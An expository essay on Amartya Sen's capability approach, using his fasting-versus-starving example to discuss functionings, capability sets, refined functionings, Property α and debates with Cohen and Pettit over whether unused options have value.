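# Fasting and Starving: Why What People Achieve Does Not Show What They Could Have Chosen

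## Sen's example and the ideas it rests on

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, not only by their income or happiness. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 1998, introduced it in a 1979 lecture and developed it through the 1980s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme has since used it as an alternative to narrower measures such as growth in national income per head. The approach depends on a distinction between what a person has achieved and what she could have achieved, which is usually illustrated with two hungry people.

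Near the end of *The Standard of Living*, two lectures he gave at Cambridge in March 1985, Sen (1985) compares a woman who is starving because she is very poor with a man who is starving because his religion leads him to go without food. Sen assumes that they are equally undernourished, so a record of their nourishment alone would not distinguish them. But only the man is fasting, because he has the alternative of eating and the woman does not.

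### Functionings, commodities and conversion

Sen calls the things a person does or is "functionings". Being well nourished, travelling, caring for a child and taking part in the life of a community are all functionings. Calling something a functioning does not imply approval. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, argues that the term has to cover bad states as well as good ones, and her list includes being depressed and belonging to a criminal network. The fasting example needs this neutral sense, because the functioning that the two people share is being undernourished. An achieved functioning is one that a person actually has, whether it is good or bad.

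Functionings differ from commodities, the goods and services people use to achieve them. Earlier in the same lectures, Sen describes two poor people. The one with the higher income eats more, but he also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is more undernourished and weaker than the other. He would rank higher by income, or even by food eaten, but Sen thinks his standard of living is obviously lower, since the point of food is the life it helps a person lead.

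Economists in this field call the step from commodities to functionings "conversion" and usually illustrate it with a bicycle. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) imagines two people, one of them disabled, who own identical bicycles but differ in their ability to get about. The disabled owner may be quite contented, perhaps because he has resigned himself to his condition, but his contentment does not make him more able to get about.

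Conversion depends on more than a person's body. Robeyns sorts the influences into personal ones (physical condition, or having learned to ride), social ones (whether custom allows women to cycle) and environmental ones (whether there are decent roads). Some of these can change while the person stays the same. Someone who cannot walk gets about far more easily in a town with free wheelchairs, ramps and accessible buses than in a town without them. Social customs also affect how many goods a person needs to achieve the same functioning, such as appearing in public without shame. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, quote at length Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day-labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

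### The capability set

A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings she could really achieve, and she ends up with one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a commuter who could walk, cycle or take the bus to work, and who takes the bus. Taking the bus is her achieved functioning, but her capability set also includes walking and cycling.

The set holds combinations of options because choosing one option can rule out another. Someone with little money may be able to eat properly or heat her flat in January, but not both. Listing "can eat" and "can keep warm" separately would make her look freer than she is.

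Basu and López-Calva give a more everyday example than starvation. A man did not go to Florida and stayed in Poland. This achievement is consistent with at least three histories: he could have gone but preferred not to, he could not afford the fare, or the United States refused him a visa. They conclude that a full assessment requires both the set of options each person was free to choose from and the option that person got.

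### The formal version

Sen put these ideas into symbols in *Commodities and Capabilities*, a short book of 1985. The economist Erik Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, a survey of the subject, restates them. Take one person and let x stand for the bundle of commodities she has. A function c turns the bundle into its useful characteristics, so that rice becomes calories and a bicycle becomes a means of transport; c is the same for everybody. A second function, f, turns those characteristics into functionings, and f is personal. It stands for one way in which this particular person, with her body and in her circumstances, can make use of what she has. Her achieved functionings b are then

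b = f(c(x)).

To get from the achievement to the capability set, let both x and f vary. She could have had other bundles of commodities; call the collection of all the bundles within her reach X. She could also have used any given bundle in other ways, and the collection of all the ways open to her is F. Her capability set is every b that she could reach by some choice from each:

Q(X) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }.

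Basu and López-Calva add a useful intermediate step. They hold the bundle x fixed and let only f vary, which gives the set of functionings a person could reach with what she already has. A man with a full larder can eat the food or leave it, so he has a choice about nourishment before he buys anything. Letting x vary as well adds the functionings he could reach by buying different goods.

To illustrate what the formula separates, suppose that a meal contains 700 calories and an adult needs to absorb 2,100 a day. The poor woman can get only one meal a day and eats it, while the religious man can get three but eats one. A third person, who is not in Sen's example, can get three meals and eats them all, but an illness of the gut lets him absorb only a third of what he eats.

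| | Most meals within reach | Meals eaten | Calories absorbed | Most calories the person could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor woman | 1 | 1 | 700 | 700 |
| Religious man | 3 | 1 | 700 | 2,100 |
| Ill man | 3 | 3 | 700 | 700 |

All three absorb 700 calories, so they have the same b as far as nourishment goes. Only the religious man's capability set includes being well nourished. The woman lacks that option because her X is too small to include any bundle that would feed her. The ill man lacks it because of his F. His body can use only a third of what he eats, so he would need nine meals a day, and he can get only three. The ill man and the religious man can get the same food and are equally nourished, so a survey that recorded only those two things would put them in the same category.

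### The argument, step by step

Sen tells the example as an illustration and does not set it out as a proof. Written as one, it runs like this.

1. The poor woman and the religious man have the same achieved functionings.
2. The man's capability set contains a combination in which he is well nourished. The woman's contains none.
3. So two people can have the same achieved functionings and different capability sets.
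4. If achieved functionings determined capability sets, then people with the same achieved functionings would always have the same capability set.
5. Therefore achieved functionings do not determine capability sets.

The steps after the second follow logically, so a critic has to challenge one of the first two. The first is not quite true as Sen tells the story. He makes the two people equal only in nourishment, and a wealthy man who fasts presumably still has a sound roof and warm clothes, which a complete list of his functionings would include. The example is easily fixed by supposing that he also gives up his house and clothes, for the same religious reason, until he matches the woman on every item. He could still return to his old life, an option she does not have.

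Premise 1 is about functionings described without information about a person's options, as a nutrition survey or a set of medical records would describe them. A subtler objection to it is that fasting and starving were never the same functioning, so the man's list contains an entry, "fasting", that the woman's lacks. Sen has a good deal of sympathy with this view, and his idea of a refined functioning, an act described together with the alternatives to it, is designed to allow it. But anyone who makes this objection concedes the point at issue, because the two lists differ only if they include information about options.

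The second premise requires that the man really could eat. The contrast with the woman would weaken if his faith meant he could not bring himself to break the fast, or if his community would punish him for breaking it. Sen stipulates that he is choosing to fast, which is fair enough because the argument needs only one possible pair of people, even an uncommon one.

### What the example does not prove

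Readers often take two further claims from the example, neither of which follows from the five steps above. The first is moral and holds that the difference between the two people's options matters, so that the woman is worse off than the man or has a stronger claim to help. The second is about evidence and holds that no observation could reveal the difference.

Schokkaert writes that fasting and starving from deprivation are "obviously not equivalent from a policy point of view". Most people will readily agree, and he is very likely right, but this moral claim is an extra premise. The formulas for b and Q don't express value, and Sen uses a separate function to rank combinations of functionings. A person can also agree that two capability sets differ but deny that the difference matters in itself. Sen describes this attitude in ordinary consumer theory, where a budget is only as good as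 the best thing the consumer can buy with it. In that theory, losing every other option would leave the consumer no worse off. Economists who hold this view can understand the fasting example and still disagree with Sen about whether unused options have any value of their own.

The way Sen tells the story counts against the stronger claim about evidence. We know that the woman has no choice because he tells us that she is very poor, and an investigator can find out whether someone is poor. The example shows that a record of achieved functionings does not *settle* what a person's options were, but it does not show that such a record is no evidence at all. In a district struck by famine, nearly everyone who is undernourished has too little food, so an investigator who assumed that an undernourished person there lacked food would seldom be wrong.

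Sen himself sometimes infers freedom from achievement. In the 1987 lecture he compares countries by life expectancy, which he treats as a sign of the freedom to live long. In his figures for 1984, South Africa had an income of $2,340 a head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. He justifies the inference on the grounds that almost everyone who has the option of a longer life takes it. This assumption about what people want is reasonable for staying alive, but a similar assumption about eating fails for the man who fasts, who could eat and chooses not to. How much outcomes can establish about freedom therefore depends partly on what else one assumes, and the example alone does not settle that.

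### From two people to one

Sen's use of the example changed somewhat. *Commodities and Capabilities* supplied the formal definitions and the idea that choosing may itself be a valuable functioning, and Sen refers back to the book in both lectures. In the Cambridge lectures of 1985, he grants that the standard of living is largely a matter of achieved functionings, then uses the two hungry people to explain why it is not entirely so.

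By August 1987, when Sen gave the Marshall Lecture to the European Economic Association in Copenhagen, he had found a second use for the case. In the lecture he still contrasts the person who fasts with the person who starves involuntarily, but he also shows that a man loses something when he loses an option he was never going to take. The man in his example prefers fasting to eating normally, but he would not necessarily like going hungry with no food to refuse. If he loses the chance to eat, he can no longer fast, because "self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice."

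In 1985, the options explained a difference between two people who behaved the same way. In 1987, they also help explain what one person will do, since a man who would fast when he has food may not want to go hungry when he has none. An economist who wants to predict his choices then has to know what he is turning down, which the description "not eating" leaves out.

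## Describing an act together with its alternatives

A person boycotts a shop only if she could buy there and decides not to, just as she can abstain only if she has a vote. Fasting likewise requires being able to eat and choosing not to. In the 1987 lecture, Sen suggests that economists can describe any functioning together with the choice behind it, as a "refined functioning," even when ordinary language has no word for the result.

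### The notation

Suppose someone picks x from S, the set of options open to her. The plain description of what she does is x. The refined description is x/S, which means "x chosen from S". If S shrinks to a set T that still contains x, and she picks x again, the plain description stays the same, but the refined one changes from x/S to x/T.

The religious man's set of options, S, contains eating a normal meal and going without food, n. Going without food when S is available, written n/S, is fasting. If he loses the chance to eat, his set of options becomes T, which contains only n. He still goes without food, but n/T is starving.

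In this notation, Sen has him rank n/S above eating, and perhaps eating above n/T. An economist who recorded only n would have to rank going without food both above and below a meal, which is impossible in a single ranking. The refined descriptions avoid this contradiction because they distinguish three things to rank.

Sen thinks refinement can also help in judging how well someone is doing. If an evaluator values x/S (choosing x from the set S) rather than x alone, she can assess a person's capability set by the element he chose from it, because the description of that element includes the options he had. Refinement therefore keeps the options that consumer theory ignores, but it doesn't settle how much they are worth.

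### "Choosing" as a separate functioning

Sen also brings freedom into the description by counting choosing as a functioning in its own right. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. This approach leaves nourishment as it was and adds an entry to the list of functionings, for which Schokkaert suggests "exercising choice with respect to what one eats". The religious man and the poor woman then have the same entry for nourishment but different entries for choice.

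Sen considers the differences between these two methods "largely matters of formal representation". Both distinguish the man from the woman, and both show a loss if the man can no longer get a meal. With the first, n/S becomes n/T, and with the second, he loses the functioning of choosing what he eats. Sen thinks the substantive question is whether a description of someone's life includes her freedom at all, and either method can include it.

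He is right about the two hungry people, but the methods are equivalent only if the entry for choosing is detailed enough. Suppose one man turns down a normal meal and another turns down a bowl of thin soup, the best food he could get. Both choose to go hungry, so a yes-or-no entry for choosing would treat them alike. Their refined descriptions would differ because the men chose from different sets. The entry could list everything each man turned down, but then it would contain the same information as S.

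### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

Ten years later, Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued more generally that people's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. He distinguished the culmination outcome, which is the final result apart from how it came about, from the comprehensive outcome, which includes the process of choice as well. Suppose a guest would like the last slice of cake. She may be pleased if the host puts it on her plate but unwilling to take it herself. The culmination outcome is the same whether the host serves her or she takes the slice, but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

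Going without food is a culmination outcome, and "going without food, chosen from S" is at least part of a comprehensive one. Schokkaert uses "refined functionings" and "comprehensive outcomes" as names for the same idea, which usually causes no problems. But a comprehensive outcome can include more than the act and the set of options, such as how the person chose. If two people are offered the same two jobs and accept the same one, x/S is identical for both, even if one thinks about it for a week and the other tosses a coin.

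### Property α and the newspaper ban

Economists often define rational behaviour by consistency between choices, without asking about the reasons for them. One of their most common requirements is the contraction condition, which Sen calls Property α and others call Chernoff's condition:

If a person chooses x from a set S, and x also belongs to a subset T of S, then she chooses x from T.

The condition seems obvious. The best option in a large set should still be the best after some of the others are removed, just as the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her own class.

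Sen's counterexample is a reader who can choose The Times, another paper or no paper, and chooses The Times. Then the government forbids people to read anything except the "authentic" stories in The Times. If the other papers really are out of reach, his options are now The Times and no paper. Both were open to him before, and he chose The Times, so Property α requires him to choose it again. Sen thinks the reader may well stop reading newspapers instead. That would violate Property α, but it would be intelligible, because reading The Times used to express a preference among newspapers and now looks more like going along with the censor.

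The set of options is not always enough to describe an act. Sen's reader would first turn to another paper in spite of the ban, and would give up newspapers only if he could not get one. While he can still get a banned paper, his options are much the same as before, yet the ban has made him stop choosing The Times. If the other papers had gone bankrupt instead, he would have had the same short list of options and might have happily gone on reading The Times.

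*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses a version of the case by Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu. In their version, a reader of the official newspaper stops reading newspapers when the government bans all but that paper and one fairly friendly to the government. Gaertner and Xu attribute his refusal to the way the government cut the list. To cover such a reader, a refined description has to include the ban as well as the remaining papers, which makes it a comprehensive outcome in the fuller sense.

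The fasting man can violate Property α too. In the simple version of his story he doesn't, because once going without food is his only option, he "chooses" it, as the property requires. If he could also have a bowl of thin soup, though, his choice might change. Offered a normal meal, the soup or nothing, he takes nothing, because he is fasting. If the normal meal is then withdrawn, he may see little point in refusing the soup and eat it. He would no longer be choosing to go without food, although he chose that from the larger set and it is still available in the smaller one.

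Some apparent violations have a simpler explanation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell a story by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a restaurant customer who orders fish when the menu offers fish and steak. On hearing that the kitchen also has frog's legs and snails, he orders steak. He wanted steak all along, but only from a good restaurant, and he learned about the restaurant from the longer menu because, in his experience, only good restaurants serve those dishes. If he had known how good the restaurant was from the start, his choice would not have depended on the menu.

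The fasting man cares about self-denial, which cannot be defined without mentioning what he gives up. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this a menu-dependent criterion, as opposed to menu-dependent information. He doesn't learn anything about hunger from losing his meal. Full information would remove the customer's apparent inconsistency but not the fasting man's.

### Whether refinement makes preference untestable

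Refinement removes all these violations. The man's first set of options becomes meal/S, soup/S and nothing/S, and his second becomes soup/T and nothing/T. The two sets now have no members in common, so the second isn't contained in the first. Property α therefore does not apply, and Sen says it "demands nothing at all" in this formulation.

A serious objection is that if every change in the options produces a new set of things to choose from, no pattern of choices could ever count as inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the stronger consistency conditions can never be violated either, including the requirement that a person choose as if from a single ranking. For each set of options, we can rank what the person chose above what she turned down. No refined option occurs in two different sets, so these rankings never conflict, and we can stack them in any order to make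 a single one. A person who picked her lunch by a different whim for every menu would pass the test. Explaining her choices by refined preferences would explain nothing, because the same explanation would fit any other choices equally well.

The man is supposed to prefer fasting (n/S) to starving (n/T). His choices from S and from T cannot show how he ranks them, because the two never appear in the same set of options. Evidence for the ranking has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from what he says or from what he does to keep S from shrinking.

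Bhattacharyya and colleagues answer the charge of emptiness by limiting which differences between sets count. For each option x, the investigator decides when choosing x from one set is the same act, in the respects that matter to the chooser, as choosing it from another, and treats those cases as one option. If she decides that the set never matters, she gets the ordinary theory, including Property α in full. If she decides that every difference matters, she gets complete refinement, and any behaviour satisfies the consistency conditions. Between these extremes, behaviour can still violate them.

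Suppose the investigator decides that the only thing that matters about the man's options is whether they include a normal meal. Then going without food is the same act, fasting, whenever he could have eaten one.

| Options open | What going without food counts as | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Meal, soup, nothing | Fasting | Takes nothing |
| Soup, nothing | Going hungry | Eats the soup |
| Meal, nothing | Fasting | Must take nothing, if he is consistent |

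Eating the soup in the second case no longer violates the condition, because his original options did not include going hungry with no meal to refuse. The third case does test the condition. He preferred fasting to a meal when soup was also available, and under the investigator's rule the absence of soup makes no difference, so he violates the condition if he eats the meal.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008) limit refinement in another way in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. They remove the options that a social norm forbids and test whether choices among the rest are consistent. This works well for another of Sen's examples, a guest who takes a pear from the fruit tray because it would be rude to take the only apple, but who takes an apple when there are two. Once the single apple is removed from the options, his choices are consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the method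 assumes people never break a norm, although a man who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years may well take the last mango. The method also fits the fasting man rather badly, because a plain rule against eating would forbid both the soup and the meal, yet he eats the soup when the meal isn't available.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, model choice in terms of the chooser's reasons. A person attends to some properties of the options and ignores the rest, and the properties she attends to may include how an option relates to its context. "Being a sacrifice" could be one such property. The theory makes predictions because it limits what she responds to. The same holds for group preferences. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, relax the axioms behind Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining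 individual preferences into social ones, so that social preferences may depend on the menu. They first specify which alternatives in the menu matter and which preferences over alternatives outside it matter, and they still obtain unique representations of social preference.

Limiting refinement keeps the theory from being empty, but it has a drawback that Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge. If the man eats the meal in the third case, he may be inconsistent, or the investigator may have misjudged what he cares about. For example, turning down the soup may have been part of his devotion. His choice alone refutes only the joint assumption that she has described his options correctly and that he chooses consistently among the options as described. If she adds another relevant feature after each violation, she will end up back at complete refinement, so the reply works only if she chooses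 the features beforehand, using evidence about his motives.

This fits Sen's (1993) argument in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He calls purely internal consistency "essentially confused". Bossert and Suzumura think their method lets his criticism and the standard theory coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think such methods do not answer his criticism, because an economist can't apply them without first knowing what the person cares about. That seems right, since the investigator in the example could not have drawn up the table without knowing that the man was fasting.

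The issue also affects axioms other than Property α. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine redescription as a general defence of the axioms, with Sen's counterexamples as one of their three major cases. Under transitivity, another basic requirement, someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses three separate choices, each between two options, in which preferences that depend on the current pair can be circular. They are circular when the options are described only by their plain outcomes, but not when the descriptions also include what would have happened under the alternative.

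### Why the pair carries more information

Refinement also bears on what a social evaluator should record about people. In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings*, Fleurbaey (2006) argues that an interest in freedom and in complete information both favour refined functionings, which pair a person's achievement with her capability set. He disputes a claim often made by defenders of the capability approach, that a capability set contains at least as much information as an achievement because it lists everything the person could have achieved, including what she did achieve.

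The religious man's capability set includes both being well nourished and being undernourished. Someone who saw only the set would not know which he was, and would probably guess wrong. The pair n/S shows that he is undernourished and also that he could have been well nourished, which his achievement alone does not show.

Schokkaert illustrates the argument with two people whose sets and achievements point in opposite directions. He draws it as a diagram, but a few made-up numbers will do. Give each person a score for health and a score for schooling, and let the two capability sets be

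Q = {(2, 2), (5, 5)}

R = {(2, 2), (3, 3), (5, 5), (8, 8)}.

R contains everything in Q and more. The person with R ends up at c = (3, 3), while the person with Q ends up at a = (5, 5). An evaluator who compares only the sets will rank the first person higher, because she had more options, some of them better, while one who compares only achievements will rank the second higher, for being healthier and better educated. Comparing (R, c) with (Q, a) lets the evaluator see both that the first person had the wider choice and that she achieved less.

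The pair does not settle which of the two is better off. An evaluator who cares only about opportunity will favour R, and one who cares only about results will favour a. But an evaluator who discards half of the pair can't see that opportunity and results conflict. Schokkaert gives a reason for keeping the achievements. Judging people by their sets alone holds them fully responsible for whatever they pick, which he thinks may be very harsh, given how limited people's ability to make decisions can be.

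The defenders of capability sets would be right under one assumption, that everybody chooses the best element of her set and the evaluator knows which one that is. He could then work out her achievement from the set. The person with R would be at (8, 8), and recording her achievement separately would add nothing. Sen's followers are badly placed to rely on this assumption because, as Schokkaert notes, it is quite important to the case for the capability approach that people do not always choose what is best for their own well-being. The man who fasts when he could eat, for example, does not choose what is best for his nourishment.

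### Asking the question a second time

In his 1985 Cambridge lectures, Sen had already noticed a possible circularity. A refined description of a person's functionings has to mention her capability set. But one can then ask which *refined* functionings were open to her, and the answer is a new set, which could go into a still more refined description. Treating choosing as a separate functioning raises the same problem, since choosing is then one of the things a person may or may not be able to do.

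In simple cases, a second round of refinement is harmless. Suppose the man's set S contains the plain functionings eating and going without (n). His refined functionings are then eating/S and n/S. Anyone who knows S can construct this new set by writing S after each member, so refining again would add no information, and neither would any later round. The definition is also not circular, because the plain functionings are defined first, without mentioning any set.

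The second round can add information when a person has some control over his own options. Suppose the man could give away everhe owns, so that he could no longer buy food. He could then bring about n/T, hunger without the means to end it, as well as eating/S and n/S. If he keeps his money and fasts, he has turned down that life as well as the meal. S alone does not show this, because it lists only what he can do about food while he still has the money. A full description of his choice would have to include the sets he could have moved to, and stop at the point where he has no further control over them.

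Sen found these formal problems interesting but perhaps not very important, as long as people accept that some kinds of freedom are part of the conditions of a person's life.

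## Whether unused options matter

An economist can write fasting as n/S and starving as n/T and still think that the option to eat was worth nothing to the man who fasted. Standard consumer theory treats unused options this way. As Schokkaert explains, Sen calls this method "elementary evaluation," in which a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best option in it.

The argument for it runs roughly as follows.

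1. A set of options is valuable to a person only for what she gets by choosing from it.
2. She knows which option is best for her, and she will choose it.
3. If the other options disappear, she still gets that one.
4. It is worth as much to her as the only option as it was when she could pick it from several.
5. So she is exactly as well off without the other options.

Some people also conclude that she is no less free, since she ends up with the same thing. Sen calls this a non-sequitur. Someone with one option has less choice than someone with ten, whatever the effect on her interests. He distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how much it adds to her well-being, and both from its bearing on whether a policy or action is right. The five steps concern only well-being, so a reader who accepts all of them can still hold that the person has lost some freedom and that whoever took it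 acted wrongly.

A variation on the fasting example helps distinguish the views. A man starts a week-long fast with a full larder. On the first night, someone secretly takes the food and makes sure he cannot get a meal elsewhere. He never opens the larder or thinks of giving up. The food is back before he breaks his fast, and he never finds out it was gone. His week went exactly as it would have with the food there, so by elementary evaluation he lost nothing.

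### Options as insurance

The least controversial reason to want an option one may not use is that one may turn out to need it. The economist David Kreps gave this idea its standard form in 1979, in a theory of people who choose a menu now and a meal from it later. In between, something may happen that changes what they want. Let p(s) be the probability of circumstance s, and let u(x, s) be how good option x is in that circumstance. In the simplest version, a menu S is then worth

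V(S) = Σ p(s) × [the highest u(x, s) of any x in S],

where the sum runs over all the circumstances.

For one commuter, walking to work is worth 10 in dry weather and 1 in the rain. The bus is worth 6 in any weather, and it rains one day in five. With both options, an average day is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Without the bus, it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. So on Sunday evening she has a reason to want the bus to run on Monday, even though she probably won't take it. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, summarises an argument by the philosopher Ian Carter that applies this reasoning to a whole life. Because we can't be sure what we will want later, more freedom makes us more likely to be able to get it.

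Kreps and Carter need to reject only premise 2, because the person doesn't yet know what will be best for her. An unused option gets all its value from the chance that she will use it, so an economist can accept this argument without giving up much. Sen would call this value instrumental. He contrasts Milton Friedman, who defended economic freedom mainly for what it produces, with James Buchanan, who thought that democratic procedures in general can't be defended that way. Socialists divide in the same way. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms by their effects on incomes and the use of resources, while Marx valued them for their own sake.

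On the first night, the man with the empty larder lacked insurance, since he might have fallen ill or lost his resolve and needed food he didn't have. By the end of the week, that danger had passed. On this argument, he has nothing to regret, just as a family whose house did not burn down is no poorer for having been uninsured.

### Options as part of a good life

Sen goes further and thinks that being able to choose may be good in itself, although economists dispute how to measure this freedom, including whether a set with more options always offers more of it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the example of Gandhi, who could have eaten well but fasted in protest against British rule in India. The option to eat mattered even if he was never going to change his mind, because he could only refuse food that he was able to eat.

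The philosopher Serena Olsaretti (2005) argues on psychological grounds that unused options matter. On Intropi's reading, she assumes that a good state such as health improves a person's life only if the person endorses it, and she thinks people are less likely to endorse what someone has forced on them. Intropi imagines a flight attendant who exercises every week because her airline would take her off flights if she gained weight. Without the rule she would still exercise, perhaps a little less, but whole-heartedly. Intropi extends the argument from threats to lost options. Someone whose family locks her in with them at Christmas may come to despise a gathering she would otherwise have enjoyed. If so, premise 4 is false, because an option can lose value by becoming the only one.

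Endorsement can't explain what the man with the empty larder lost, since he endorsed his fast all week. Intropi discusses a similar case, in which the guest at Christmas wrongly believes she could leave. He replies that people usually know what they are free to do, and that a liberal state should not deceive them about it. Both points are reasonable, but the first shows only that such cases are uncommon, and the second is a reason not to deceive the guest but doesn't show that she had a worse Christmas.

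Refined functionings allow for a loss. The man believed he was turning down food, but there was none, so his week lacked something he valued about it. In other cases, many people think that a loss can make someone's life worse even if he never discovers it. A man whose wife only pretends to love him, for example, has a worse marriage than he believes. The fast is less clear, because the man did decide every day not to eat, and most religions would presumably give him credit for that. Sen's point that someone who fasts may dislike going hungry with no food to refuse applies much better to a man who knows his food is gone than to one who doesn't.

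### Natasha's evening out

Taking away an option can also wrong a person, whether or not she would have used it. In Sen's 2005 paper, a woman called Natasha decides, after thinking it over, to go out for the evening. Authoritarian "guardians of society" might force her to stay at home, but they might instead order her to go out, which she was going to do anyway. Sen thinks this order still violates her freedom, because being forced to go out is different from choosing to.

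Sen uses the case to distinguish two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns a person's ability to do what she would value doing. The process aspect concerns how things come about, including whether she decides for herself. If the guardians make Natasha stay in and polish other people's shoes, they violate both. If they order her to go out, they violate mainly the process aspect. Sen says that they may also reduce her opportunities, since a plausible account of opportunity can include having options. A supporter of elementary evaluation would say that her opportunities are as good as ever, but could still condemn the order, because the objection to it need not depend on how good her evening was.

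Sen doesn't think capabilities can cover the process aspect. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men. Someone who cared only about equalizing the capability to live long could therefore argue for giving men more care than women with the same illness, which would be unfair to the women.

The distinction helps with the secret theft too. Suppose that mice had eaten the food and snow had closed the roads. The man's options would have shrunk by just as much, but nobody would have wronged him. If this loss seems less bad than the theft, the feeling that the thief took something valuable is at least partly about how the thief behaved, and it is weaker evidence that the uneaten food was worth anything to the man.

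### Cohen's objection

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen gave choice too much weight. He agreed that goods matter because of what they do for people, but he pointed out that they do a great deal for people who choose nothing. Babies get nourishment from food without exercising any capability, and adults can get it from a drip. People who live where there is no malaria are healthier for it, though most did nothing to get rid of the disease. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" view of well-being, in which good things count only if people achieve them for themselves.

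Olsaretti presents a dilemma. If freedom requires active control, an approach based on freedom leaves out much of what makes a life go well. If it doesn't, living without malaria can count as a freedom, and the word "freedom" seems to cover any good thing that happens to someone.

Cohen thought that options had some value. His category "midfare" covers everything that goods do for people, including the opportunities they provide. Sen complained that it fails to distinguish the rich man who fasts from the poor man who starves. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, finds the complaint uncharitable, since Cohen can say that the two men have the same nourishment but different opportunities. He can also say that the man with the empty larder had the same nourishment before and after the theft, but different opportunities. Cohen's objection counts against anyone who thinks the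 value of a life lies entirely in its options. Getting rid of malaria, for example, removes the option of catching it at home, which hardly anybody would want.

Begon defends the capability approach while conceding most of Cohen's points. She agrees that freedom requires control and that people can benefit from things they did nothing to bring about. But she treats capabilities as a goal for public policy, so they don't have to account for everything that makes a life go well. In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of one of Sen's books, Cohen identified two values in the successful exercise of freedom, that the world is as I want it and that I made it so. He thought the second sometimes matters little. Begon replies that it matters a great deal in politics, because a government that overrides people's choices for their own good treats them as unfit to decide.

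She thinks a government has good reason to fight malaria, since healthy people can do more, but that it should not act without consulting the people affected. She compares acting without consultation to forced sterilisation, which is objectionable not only because it takes away the chance to have children. One resident can't have the final say on whether a whole district has malaria, because that decision would also bind the neighbours. Control in such cases means taking part in a democratic decision, which offers little to someone who loses the vote.

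Begon says she is not trying to persuade people who don't already value autonomy. To those who do, she can explain why it would be wrong for a government to secretly empty the man's larder, and she doesn't have to show that his week went any worse. She therefore doesn't dispute premises 1 to 4, and objects only to judging policy by well-being.

### Pettit and decisive preference

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) answers Cohen differently, arguing that Sen never required people to do everything for themselves. On Pettit's reading, a person is free to have A or B if her preference between them is decisive, meaning that she gets A if she prefers A and B if she prefers B, and gets it *because* she prefers it.

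A person has direct control over an outcome if her own choice settles it, and indirect control if it depends on what she would have chosen. In an example Pettit takes from Sen, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know she would have refused it, although they think it would improve her chances. She makes no choice, but her preference determines what happens. Another of Sen's examples is a police force that keeps the streets safe for people who don't want to be mugged. Cohen suspected that in such cases people just happen to get what they want. Pettit replies that the police do respond to what citizens want, because citizens would make them change if they stopped doing so.

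A person can get what she prefers even if her preference doesn't determine what she gets. Pettit considers a prisoner who adapts until he prefers prison to life outside. If getting what he prefers made him free, any prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. To be free, he must also be able to leave if he wants to.

Pettit thinks Sen's argument supports a condition that Sen does not state, which is that a capability must not depend on someone else's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who spends his income on his poor subjects. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and hospital treatment abroad, and the ruler doesn't mind if they turn any of it down. Their preferences are decisive, but only while he feels generous. In a worse version, they have to flatter him and his favourites to keep the benefits. Pettit thinks the subjects are much better off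 than before but still lack capabilities.

Pettit can firmly say that the man with the empty larder lost his freedom to eat or not as soon as the food went. The man wanted no food and got none, but he would have got none whatever he wanted. If the thief were watching and would return the food the moment the man felt hungry, the man's preference would decide whether he ate, but only because the thief allowed it, and Pettit would still not call him free. If a servant has locked up the food on the man's own orders and has to bring him a meal whenever he asks, the man has lost no freedom, even though he can't reach the food himself.

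Pettit gives the best explanation of why the man is less free. He also rejects premise 1, because he thinks this kind of power over one's life makes the life better. The example of the ruler supports him up to a point, but it is persuasive partly because of the flattery and the thought that the benefits might end. In the secret theft, the man never had to please anybody and the food was returned, so it is harder to say what he lost apart from freedom.

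### People who choose badly

In these examples the person had no reason to regret the option he left unused. But people also pass up options that are better than the ones they take, and elementary evaluation then gives different results depending on whether we value a set of options by its best element or by the one chosen. Suppose two people have the same treatable illness and the same access to a doctor, but only one goes. They are equally well placed by the first method, but the one who stayed at home is worse off by the second.

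An evaluator who looks only at options has to treat the two alike, even if one of them dies. Schokkaert finds this harsh and points out that the problem gets worse with time. An old person's options depend heavily on what she decided when she was young, and he asks how long she should remain responsible for her mistakes. A girl who leaves school at fifteen may have had the same options as her classmates, but by fifty she may have far fewer than they do.

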